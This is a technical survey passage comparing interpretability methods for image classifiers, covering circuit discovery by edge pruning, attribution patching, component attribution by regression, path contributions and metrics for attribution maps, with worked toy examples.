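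The rules that make the graph readable can also leave out connections the network uses. A car channel combines windows and wheels, but the images that most activate a window channel may be mostly of houses, so the overlap rule could drop the connection between the two channels. Ignoring rises also leaves out inhibition, which InceptionV1's car channel depends on. Liu and colleagues point out that windows in the lower part of that channel's view and wheels in the upper part reduce its response.

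Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting every channel in them to zero. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this lowered ResNet50's average logit from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of random channels lowered it only to 15.7, and removing channels outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. In three transformers, average accuracy fell from 74% to 40%, but only to 73% after random removals.

These results show that the circuits contain necessary parts, but Kwon and colleagues did not run a circuit alone, so the results don't show that the circuits are sufficient. The comparison with random channels also favours the method, which starts from unusually active channels, while many random ones will be nearly inactive on the same image. Random channels matched for activity would make a stricter comparison. The method can also miss links because, like Ahmad and colleagues' method, it removes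 one source at a time. In the worked example, it would link neither a1 nor a2 to h.

### The transformer as a graph

Żukowska and colleagues search for sufficient circuits made of edges. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts ACDC, an algorithm for language models that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. On a task of completing a span of years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2-small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

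The nodes of Vi-CD's graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. Each node's input is the sum of earlier nodes' contributions to the residual stream. Each contribution is an edge, and an investigator can change one without changing the others.

A vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 11,611 such edges if each head has its own set of incoming edges. Vi-CD instead gives the heads in each layer one shared attention-input node, so an edge runs from an earlier node to the whole group of heads. Each head still sends its output separately. This reduces the number of edges into attention from 10,440 to 870 and the total to 2,041. With shared inputs, a circuit can show that an early head's output reaches the attention heads of layer 8, but not which of the 12 heads there use it.

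### Replacing the object with background

Vi-CD removes an edge by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted image. Żukowska and colleagues take their inpainted photographs, in which background replaces the object, from ForAug, an edited version of ImageNet. They use 128 pairs for each class and keep only photographs that the full model classifies correctly.

For a candidate circuit, the input to a node v is

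in(v) = sum over earlier nodes u of [i(u,v) × r(u, clean) + (1 − i(u,v)) × r(u, corrupted)],

where r is a node's contribution to the residual stream, and i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the normal run on the photograph. With none, it is the run on the background alone.

Suppose three earlier nodes contribute 4, 2 and 1 to a later node on a picture of a zebra, and 1, 2 and 0 when the zebra is removed from the picture. The later node's normal input is 7. Removing the first edge replaces its 4 with 1, so the input becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Removing the second edge changes nothing, because that node contributes 2 either way. Vi-CD therefore discards edges that respond only to the background, which matters for an audit if the background is the spurious cue.

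Hanna and colleagues, who use nearly the same formula, specify that a node's "clean" contribution comes from the current run, in which some of that node's own inputs may already be corrupted. If it came from an untouched run on the photograph, cutting an early edge would have no effect on later nodes, and the test would not show whether the circuit works as a whole.

### Pruning one edge at a time

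The search begins with the complete graph and works back from the logits. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn. If the score for the target class changes by less than a threshold, the edge stays out for good and the next test starts from the smaller graph. Otherwise the edge goes back in. (An appendix to Żukowska and colleagues' paper words this rule the other way round, but that must be a slip, since it would discard the most important edges.)

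The important difference from Ahmad and colleagues' method is that removed edges stay removed, so each edge is tested for whether the circuit still needs it after the earlier cuts.

However, small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.05, 1,800 cuts could lower the logit by as much as 90, although some cuts will raise it. Żukowska and colleagues therefore set the threshold separately for each class, aiming to retain more than 80% of performance. For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the threshold ranges from 0.016 to 0.072 across the 20 classes they list.

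They then check the finished circuit's classification accuracy, which is a useful precaution because a different measure guided the pruning. Suppose the zebra logit is 12, the horse logit is 9, and one edge carries evidence against horses. Cutting that edge might raise the horse logit to 13 without changing the zebra logit. The pruning rule would allow the cut, but the circuit would then classify the zebra as a horse. Accuracy on zebra pictures would reveal this mistake, but not whether the circuit classifies horses as zebras.

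Judging edges by a single score can also hide the parts of a model that work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC tended to miss such parts in language models. Vi-CD's circuits may likewise leave out edges that lower the target score, and those could be the edges someone needs to understand a misclassification.

### Estimating the cuts from gradients

Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once. With 2,041 edges and 128 images, finding the circuit for one class takes about 261,000 runs of the network on single images. The larger graph, without the shared attention-input node, would need about 1.5 million.

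Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of this work by estimating the effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compute

estimated effect = (corrupted signal − clean signal) × gradient,

where the gradient is that of the output score with respect to the edge's signal, measured on the clean input. One forward run on each image and one backward run to compute the gradients give an estimate for every edge at once. For 128 pairs, that is 384 runs. The investigator then ranks the edges and keeps the strongest.

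The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the clean signal and the corrupted one, which is often untrue. On a small language model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched the measured effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The approximation fails completely if the score is flat around the clean signal, because the gradient is then zero however much a full replacement would change the score.

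EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, addresses this problem by adapting Integrated Gradients. It blends the corrupted input into the clean one in several steps, usually five, and averages the gradients across them. If the score changes anywhere between the two inputs, the gradients at some of these steps should reflect it. EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, but far less than testing every edge. On six tasks with GPT-2-small, its circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Circuits built from measured single-edge effects did better than EAP-IG's on some tasks.

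Both shortcuts rank edges separately, so the top-ranked edges may not form a working circuit. For example, they may include an edge into a node whose output doesn't connect to anything else in the subgraph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this problem can be serious in language models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

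Syed and colleagues had earlier found that EAP beat ACDC overall, but they measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with such a reference and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. The accuracy comparison is therefore more relevant for someone who wants a circuit that works on its own. As a compromise, Syed and colleagues suggest discarding the weakest edges with EAP and then running ACDC on the rest.

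### How small the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on ViT-B and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. All the methods used the same simplified graph. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept near-perfect accuracy on the target class with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG's circuits needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. EAP did hardly better than random pruning. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

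This is good evidence that testing edges in sequence finds much smaller sufficient circuits than ranking them by gradients. It also shows that a large transformer can name an object using a few hundred connections, with background signals in all the others. But the comparison covers only approximations that need little compute. Żukowska and colleagues did not include the stronger method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, adjusting all of them together. On GPT-2-small, that method found circuits that matched the model more closely than those of earlier methods, and it scaled to a 13-billion-parameter language model.

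A circuit with few edges can still be hard to understand. Each MLP counts as one node although it contains thousands of neurons. An edge from an MLP to a later layer shows that the MLP's output matters there, but not whether that output concerns stripes, legs or the outline of the animal. For this reason, Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their edges with an analysis of neurons.

### Circuits of related classes

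If circuits reflect what a classifier has learned about objects, similar classes should have similar circuits. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The Pembroke corgi's circuit was much more similar to the Cardigan corgi's than to the revolver's or that of the tench, a fish. The revolver's closest matches were the rifle and the assault rifle. For comparison, two random circuits that each contained 10% of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.05.

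The pattern makes sense, and a method that returned arbitrary edges would not produce it. However, some of the overlap may arise because OpenCLIP uses class names for scoring. The names of two corgi breeds probably have similar vectors, so the breeds' scores would rise and fall together, and mostly the same edges would affect both.

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that distinguish one class from another. Most of the edges in these circuits had already appeared in the separate circuits for both classes, which suggests that much of a "zebra circuit" helps recognise objects in general. The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because they pooled the edges from repeated searches for each class, and a large pool will share many edges with any other circuit.

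### Redundancy and the order of the cuts

Pruning in sequence partly solves the redundancy problem. In the worked example, a1 and a2 each supply enough signal to fill h alone, and the class score is 7. Suppose both units become inactive when the object is removed from the image. Sequential pruning tests a1 first and removes it because the score stays at 7. Removing a2 as well would lower the score to 1, since nothing is left to replace its signal. The edge from a2 therefore stays, and the circuit shows where h gets its signal.

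The four approaches give different answers for the same two edges:

| Method | Effect of a1 on the score | Effect of a2 on the score | Edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one signal at a time | 0 | 0 | neither |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | neither |
| EAP-IG with five steps | −2.4 | −2.4 | both |
| Sequential pruning, a1 first | 0 | −6 | a2 only |

EAP fails because h is already at its limit on the clean image, so a small change in either unit has no effect. EAP-IG succeeds because h is still below its limit in the first two of the five steps. With very many steps, its estimates would be −3 each, together accounting for the full drop of 6.

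Redundancy could explain part of the tenfold difference in size, because a method that includes every redundant route will produce larger circuits than one that keeps a single route, even if both work correctly. EAP-IG's poor ranking may well explain most of the gap on ViT-B, but a smaller circuit is not always a better account of the network.

Sequential pruning would have kept a1 instead if it had tested a2 first. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads, either of which could produce the output alone. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. The order also mattered in one of their experiments on a trained language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits. An early choice between two similar edges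 also changes which later edges the circuit needs, so small differences can grow. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for one class differ between runs on different images, and they attribute this to real redundancy in the model.

Greedy pruning can also keep too much. If one edge raises the class score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both would leave the score unchanged. A search that removes one edge at a time, and keeps any edge whose removal changes the score a lot, will keep both because it never tests removing them together.

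The edges that pruning removes are the greater concern for an auditor. Suppose a classifier can recognise a freight car either by its wheels or by the graffiti on its side. Both are part of the object, so both vanish from the inpainted image and both routes are candidates for the circuit. If pruning reaches the graffiti route first, it removes that route, and the finished circuit still recognises freight cars by their wheels, even though the full classifier also responds to graffiti. Searching again with the edges in a different order could reveal the missing route, but would take another quarter of a million runs.

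## Predicting the effect of interventions without drawing a graph

The circuit that recognises freight cars only by their wheels poorly predicts what the full classifier would do without its wheel filters, because the circuit would fail while the classifier would still recognise freight cars by their graffiti.

Shah and colleagues aim to predict the effects of interventions. In their view, understanding how a network's parts shape a prediction means being able to say how the prediction would change if any given set of parts were missing. The full wiring diagram is the network itself, so one could use it to work out every such change, but it is as complicated as what it is supposed to explain. They look for a much simpler formula to predict these changes, and argue that a list with one score per unit may be enough.

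### Component counterfactuals

The component counterfactual f(z, S) is the network's output on an image z when every unit in the set S is ablated. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the margin as the output. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

Nobody can run every removal. A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has 2 to the power of 22,720 possible sets, a number with 6,840 digits. A component model is a formula that estimates the counterfactual from the list of removed units, without running the network. Shah and colleagues choose a linear one:

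predicted margin = b + sum of w(i) over the units i that remain,

where b and the scores w(i) are constants for one image. Removing unit i always lowers the prediction by w(i), whatever else is missing. There is no obvious reason why this should work in a network that clips and recombines its signals dozens of times, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They treat it as something to test.

### Fitting the scores

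Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), estimates the scores for one image as follows:

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed share of the units, such as 5%.
2. Set the weights of those units to zero, run the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat with many other random sets.
4. Choose b and the scores that minimise the total squared difference between the predicted and recorded margins.

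Suppose a photograph of a freight car activates three filters, for wheels (W), doors (D) and graffiti (G). A later unit adds 3 for wheels and 3 for doors but cannot exceed 4, graffiti adds 2, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 3. With each letter equal to 1 if the filter is in place and 0 if it is not,

margin = min(4, 3W + 3D) + 2G − 3.

Three filters allow only eight removals, so we can run them all. The regression gives each filter a score of 2, with b = −2.5. Alternatively, we can remove one filter at a time from the intact network, which gives scores of 1 for wheels, 1 for doors and 2 for graffiti. We can then predict the margin after a joint removal by subtracting the removed filters' scores from the intact margin of 3.

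| Removed | True margin | Regression | One-at-a-time scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| wheels | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| doors | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| graffiti | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| wheels, doors | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| wheels, graffiti | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| doors, graffiti | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| all three | −3 | −2.5 | −1 |

The one-at-a-time scores are exact for single removals, but they wrongly predict that the classifier will still recognise the freight car without both its wheels and doors. The regression's predictions are all off by 0.5. Its score for wheels is an average, because the wheel filter contributes 1 when the door filter is in place and 3 when it is missing. The graffiti ranks first in the one-at-a-time scores but ties with the wheels and doors in the regression.

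### The test on unseen removals

Shah and colleagues applied COAR to two CNNs and a vision transformer. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Units | Removed in each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 |

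They then drew new random sets, ran the network without them, and calculated the correlation between the true and predicted margins for each image. With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters removed, the average correlation was 0.65. The best of the four alternatives, which scored filters by removing them one at a time, reached 0.34. The other three used gradients, and one of them closely resembles attribution patching.

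Squaring the correlations shows that COAR's scores account for about 42% of the variation in the margin from one removal to another, and the one-at-a-time scores for about 12%. These figures slightly overstate how well the scores predict the margin, because a correlation ignores errors of scale. A method that predicted every change at half its true size could still have a perfect correlation.

COAR did about as well in other settings. The correlation was 0.74 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 0.85 for a network with a single hidden layer and about 0.7 for a CLIP classifier. It was 0.7 on chest X-rays, where Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart instead of the margin.

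More runs would probably not close the remaining gap. Using a fifth as many removals lowered the correlation for the ResNet-18 only from 0.7 to 0.65, which suggests that most of the error comes from the additive formula. On the ResNet-50, COAR still beat the one-at-a-time scores with a fifth of the removals. That is 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 22,720 needed to test each filter separately, so its advantage does not come only from more computation. Each joint removal provides information about 1,136 filters instead of one.

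COAR still needs a lot of compute because it starts from scratch for every image. Scoring 128 images on the ViT takes 25.6 million runs, about a hundred times as many as Vi-CD needs to find a circuit for one class. However, COAR also scores about 40 times as many parts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes avoiding the same problem in language models by training one function that predicts the scores for any new example.

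The scores can also help name units. Shah and colleagues looked up the images on which individual ResNet-50 filters had their highest scores. One filter's images showed purple flowers, another's watch faces and a third's glass-shaped objects, while other filters had a mixture with no obvious theme. Picking images by a filter's effect on the margin seems better for an audit than picking them by its activation, since an active filter may have no effect.

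### Why single removals predict joint removals badly

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of a joint intervention equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. In the freight-car example, removing the wheel and door filters causes a 4-point drop, with 1 point from each filter and 2 from their interaction. Removing 1,136 filters involves 644,680 pairs, so interactions can have a large combined effect even if each one is tiny. COAR has no interaction terms either, but it measures every filter in networks that already lack about 5% of the others, so each filter's score includes its average interaction with them.

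Their measurements on GPT-2-small show how large interactions can get. The model's task is to complete a sentence with the right name, and the measured output is that name's lead over the wrong one. Replacing the signals of the 26 attention heads in a published circuit with signals from a different sentence lowered the lead by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Disrupting them lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was disrupted too, so no single score for that group can describe both results. GPT-2-small is a language model, so the numbers need not carry over to image classifiers, but the theorem does.

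One-at-a-time tests are still right about single cuts, which they measure directly. The problem arises when someone collects the units that passed and treats them as a working mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues' graphs keep about one hidden unit in seven, so running such a graph alone would mean removing about 86% of the units. If single effects poorly predict what happens when 5% of the filters are removed, they are unlikely to do better at 86%. The figure of 0.34 does not measure the accuracy of their graphs, though. Ahmad and colleagues average effects on the class logit over images of a class, and interactions that vary from image to image may partly cancel in the average. Vi-CD is less exposed to the problem of combining single effects, because it tests each edge after making the earlier cuts.

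COAR has a related weakness when two filters can fully replace each other, like a1 and a2 in the earlier example. Removing a random 5% of filters takes out both in only one run in 400, so COAR would score them at about 0.3 each and predict a loss of 0.6 from removing both, when the true loss is 6. This error would barely affect the test on unseen removals, because those sets are random too. An auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular group of filters should remove that group and measure the loss.

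The scores also depend on how much of the network is missing. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores for the ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters removed and another with 10% removed. The 5% set was better at predicting the effects of small removals, and the 10% set was better for large ones. Heavier removals reveal more about how filters substitute for each other, but they leave a network that is less like the original. Removing 15% of the filters at random badly damages the accuracy of both ResNets, but not of the ViT.

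A milder intervention reduces the problem. Shah and colleagues halved the signals of the chosen filters in the CIFAR-10 network instead of zeroing them, which also keeps later layers closer to their normal range. The correlation then stayed above 0.75 for most removal fractions between 1% and 40%. This fits another result from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, that interactions shrink as the changes to the signals get smaller.

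### What a list of scores leaves out

Two networks can have the same scores and work differently. Change the freight-car formula to

margin = W + D + 2WD + 2G − 2,

so that wheels and doors reinforce each other instead of overlapping. The regression again gives every filter a score of 2, with b = −2.5. But removing the wheel filter from the intact network now costs 3 points instead of 1. An engineer who wanted to know whether the classifier could cope with hidden wheels would get the same list for a network that copes well and one that copes badly.

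Adding interaction terms would distinguish these two networks, but it would not always reveal the order in which units act or the route a signal takes. Suppose the margin falls by 4 points whether we remove filter p, filter q or both. Perhaps p feeds q, or both feed a later unit that requires both inputs. These arrangements have identical effects on the margin, so even a complete table of removals cannot distinguish them. Recording q's signal while p is off would show whether p feeds q, and Kwon and colleagues' sensitivity score for linking channels does something similar.

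Knowing the routes by which a filter affects the output matters most when the filter has several uses, like the wheel unit that fed both the car and truck scores in the toy network. Separate lists of scores for the two classes would show both effects, but not which connection to cut. COAR's definition of a component includes single connections, so an investigator could score edges in the same way. This would combine the two approaches by producing a graph with additive scores on its edges. When Shah and colleagues edit a classifier, however, they use their scores to choose whole filters or weight rows to remove.

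Several methods take interactions into account. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored the filters of Inception-v3, a large CNN, with the averaging method that would detect both a1 and a2. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters destroyed the network's ImageNet accuracy. But the averaging again leaves one number per filter, so it does not show which filters interact. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the interactions separate. It fits a large collection of small decision trees to the results of random removals, then extracts the most important combinations from them.

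Butler and colleagues tried this on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, using multiple-choice history questions. The pruned model answered new questions more accurately when their formula chose which heads to keep than when an additive one did. Interactions made up a larger share of the effects in later layers. However, they studied only three layers at a time, a far smaller problem than scoring every filter in a ResNet-50, and they concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, also object to the additive assumption in methods like COAR, but their alternative perturbs the particles that a physics classifier takes as input, not the classifier's internal units.

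### Contributions of whole paths

The strongest case for looking beyond unit scores in image classifiers comes from Liu and colleagues, whose method, Complete Path Contribution, assigns a number to every route from a pixel to the output. A path contains one unit from each layer. The method fades in the image from a baseline, such as a black picture, and adds up the effect that travels along the path:

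contribution = ∫ (product of the gradients along the path) × (change in the pixel) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. All the contributions together equal the difference between the two outputs. Adding up the paths through one unit gives that unit's contribution, and the same works for an edge or a channel.

This method decomposes the network's normal behaviour and never intervenes by cutting or replacing anything inside the network. Liu and colleagues still call it causal because a gradient is the effect of a very small change. Their toy network, which computes a + b − ab, illustrates the difference between decomposition and intervention. Each input has a direct path to the output and another path through a unit that computes the product. When a = b = 1, the output is 1.

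| Path | Contribution | Effect of its presence, others intact |
|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 |
| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 |
| b, direct | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

Cutting either product path removes the whole −1, so the single effects count the interaction twice. The contributions split the interaction equally and add up to the output. But a contribution does not necessarily predict the effect of an intervention. Here, using −0.5 to forecast the effect of cutting one path would give an error of 0.5.

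The predicted and measured effects were closer on a trained network. Liu and colleagues studied the unit in their digit classifier that responds strongly to 3s. They reset groups of the paths leading out of it to their values on a black image, for all 100 combinations of a digit class and an output logit. The effect of resetting all the positive paths, all the negative paths or every path closely matched the sum of the contributions. This is good evidence for large groups of paths, but it comes from one unit in a small network.

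The paths also show that a low unit score can come from strong paths that cancel, as in this unit's effect on the score for "3", or from paths that are all weak. Cutting one connection could have a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second. Cancellation was widespread in the digit classifier. Liu and colleagues compared the size of the positive and negative contributions with the net effect. This ratio was roughly three times as large when they separated individual paths as when they separated only the unit's outgoing edges. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same result.

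Paths are hard to use as an explanation because there are so many. Liu and colleagues report that less than 0.1% of the paths in the digit classifier account for half of the output difference, while the same share takes about 1% of a layer's edges or nearly 10% of its neurons. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is more than a million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. Their search algorithm can find the strongest paths without listing every path. It took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the top 100,000 in a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, but someone still has to interpret them.

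For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, they used a coarser division, tracing paths through pairs of attention heads in two chosen layers. Across 50 photographs of pill bottles, the paths through a head in both layers made a small net contribution because positive and negative parts of similar size mostly cancelled. Some patterns of interaction between heads changed sign from one photograph to another, so an average over the class would hide them.

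## Do the graphs explain predictions better than attribution maps?

An attribution map usually takes seconds to compute, while the graph for one ImageNet class took Ahmad and colleagues between 19 minutes and almost three hours. For an auditor who only wants to know which part of a photograph affected the prediction, the wait is worthwhile only if the graph gives a better answer. Ahmad and colleagues turned their graphs into maps, using the formula given earlier, and report that these maps are more stable and more faithful than those of standard attribution methods.

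### The two measures

To measure stability, they use the local Lipschitz estimate. They add random noise to an image, recompute the map and divide the change in the map by the change in the image:

estimate = largest value of ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over the noisy copies x′,

where s(x) is the map for image x, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. They make ten noisy copies of each image. A low estimate means a stable map.

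Suppose an image has four pixels, and a noisy copy changes each pixel by 0.1, putting it at a distance of 0.2 from the original. If the attribution map's four values change by +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3, the map moves by 0.6, and the ratio of the map's change to the image's change is 3. A second copy at the same distance raises all four map values by 0.1, so the map moves by 0.2 and the ratio is 1. The estimate is the larger ratio, 3.

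For faithfulness they use IROF (iterative removal of features), which Rieger and Hansen introduced in *IROF* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar colour.
2. Rank the regions by their average importance on the map.
3. Blank out the top region with an average colour, then the top two, and so on until no regions are left.
4. After each step, divide the class probability by its original value.
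5. Plot the results as a curve and take the area above it. A faithful map should make the probability fall early, which gives a large area.

Suppose a picture of a freight car has four regions. Blanking the graffiti removes 50% of the original probability, the wheels 30%, the doors 20% and the sky nothing.

| Order on the map | Share of the probability left | IROF |
|---|---|---|
| graffiti, wheels, doors, sky | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
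| wheels, doors, graffiti, sky | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.58 |
| sky, doors, wheels, graffiti | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.30 |

The score depends only on how a map ranks the regions, so a map that assigns almost all the importance to the graffiti scores the same as one that ranks it barely ahead of the wheels.

### The comparison

Ahmad and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and four networks on ten ImageNet classes: ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and a small ConvNeXt. They scored the maps on the images they had held back for testing. These were the rival methods:

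| Method | How it scores the pixels |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | covers one patch at a time and records the fall in the score |
| RISE | covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the score |
| Saliency | takes the size of the gradient at each pixel |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients between a blank image and the real one |
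| Gradient SHAP | does the same from several random starting images |
| DeconvNet | passes the score back to the pixels and drops negative signals on the way |
| Excitation Backprop | shares the score out backwards in proportion to positive contributions |

The graph-based maps had the lowest Lipschitz estimates in every experiment, by what Ahmad and colleagues call a significant margin. On IROF, the maps beat every rival for LeNet and the CIFAR-10 network except Excitation Backprop, which scored about the same. Ahmad and colleagues claim no such lead for the four ImageNet networks, so the case for greater faithfulness rests on two small datasets. They say only that all the methods agree on how the ImageNet networks differ and that ConvNeXt is "more trustable" than the others.

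### Why a map might be stable

A map that was the same for every image would have a perfect Lipschitz estimate of zero, so stability is useful only if the map is also faithful. Ahmad and colleagues attribute their maps' stability to their method's ability to leave out distracting units, but the comparison favours their maps whichever units they use.

One advantage is low resolution. The deep layers of a CNN typically produce maps of 7×7 or 14×14 cells for an image of 224×224 pixels (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). Enlarging a 7×7 map to the size of the image spreads each cell over 32×32 pixels. In the four-pixel example, a map that gave every pixel the average of the four values would not change for the first noisy copy, because the rises and falls cancel. Its estimate would be 1 instead of 3. If the values of a pixel-level map changed independently,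 averaging them over blocks of 32×32 pixels would divide the estimate by 32.

Another is that the graph-based maps use signals, while several rivals use gradients. Suppose a unit outputs zero until a pixel reaches 1, then rises by the same amount as the pixel. If noise moves the pixel from 0.99 to 1.01, the unit's signal changes by 0.01, half the change in the pixel. The gradient jumps from 0 to 1, which is 50 times the change in the pixel, and a smaller step across the threshold would make that ratio larger. According to the documentation of Captum, a software library for attribution, the Lipschitz measure can be unbounded for this reason and is not always appropriate.

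Ahmad and colleagues use one graph for an image and all its noisy copies, so the choice of units cannot change between copies. The test therefore does not show whether the method would find the same units in new data. A gradient method recalculates its attributions for each copy.

Low resolution and smooth signals may not fully explain the lead, because the graph-based maps also beat Occlusion and RISE, which work with patches and use no gradients. New random masks can change RISE's map even when the image stays the same, a disadvantage that Occlusion doesn't have. The fixed choice of units could account for the rest of the lead, or the units might carry less noise than others in their layer. Scoring a map from randomly chosen units would help separate these explanations.

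A low Lipschitz estimate isn't always desirable, either, because a correct explanation should change when noise changes the classifier's reasons. *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes this criticism and describes an alternative, local surrogate stability, which penalises an explanation only when it changes and the model's behaviour does not. The choice of measure can also reverse the verdict on whether explanations are stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored explanations of business decision models from 0 (unstable) to 1 (stable). Explanations of one family of models scored 0.05 to 0.40 on a Lipschitz measure, but 0.60 to 0.95 on a measure that gives more weight to the most important features.

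### What the IROF scores can show

IROF is harder to satisfy with an empty map, but a map can score well on it without using the network at all. Rieger and Hansen included an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph and knows nothing about the classifier. These are some of their scores for ResNet101 on ImageNet, multiplied by 100:

| Order of removal | IROF |
|---|---|
| random | 61.0 |
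| edge detector | 74.5 |
| Saliency | 75.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.8 |

The edge detector achieved 80% of the improvement over random removal that Grad-CAM, the best method on that network, did. On photographs of skin diseases, it beat both Saliency and Integrated Gradients. Most photographs in these collections show one main object, so a map that highlights the object will do well, whether or not it reflects how the classifier recognises the object.

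The near tie with Excitation Backprop supports this reading. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that methods which pass back only positive contributions lose information at every layer, until the final map is almost the same whatever they started from. With the rule Excitation Backprop uses, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one picture were nearly identical. A method can therefore match the graph-based maps on IROF even if its maps barely depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

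#### The missing rival

The comparison's most important omission is Grad-CAM, which also uses the channels of a deep layer. It multiplies each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM had the highest score on four of Rieger and Hansen's five ImageNet networks and came third on the other.

At the end of a ResNet, Grad-CAM and Ahmad and colleagues' intervention give almost the same information. The network averages each of its final channels over the image, multiplies the average by a weight for the class, and adds up the products to get the logit. If a channel averages 2 and its weight is 1.5, removing it lowers the logit by exactly 3. Apart from a constant that all channels share, Grad-CAM multiplies the channel by the same 1.5, so the channel's part of the map also averages 3, and the intervention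 adds nothing to what the gradient gives. Ahmad and colleagues use this number to choose which channels to include for a whole class, while Grad-CAM uses it to set how much each channel counts in one image.

The comparison also omits layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the score back layer by layer, but it includes two related methods. Excitation Backprop follows one LRP rule, and Gradient × Input is equivalent to another in simple networks.

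Leaving out Grad-CAM also makes the comparison unequal, because most of the remaining methods have to explain the whole network, down to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) measured the effect of this difference in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They put four photographs of different classes into a grid and checked how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on the photograph of that class. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input spread it almost evenly over the grid when applied at the pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer of the same networks.

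Smoothing the maps had a similar effect. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps made them better than Grad-CAM's on VGG19, an older CNN. Smoothing also helped Gradient × Input on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) found that the layer also matters in removal tests, where Grad-CAM did better from a network's penultimate layer than from an intermediate one. A method may therefore beat pixel-level gradients only because of the layer it uses and the smoothness of its maps.

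#### Blanked regions

Blanking a region of the image has the same weakness as zero ablation inside the network. The probability may fall because flat patches are unlike anything in the training set. Rieger and Hansen fill each region with the average colour of the whole dataset. Ahmad and colleagues describe filling it with the region's own average, which would hardly change a plain white patch of a white wolf, even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

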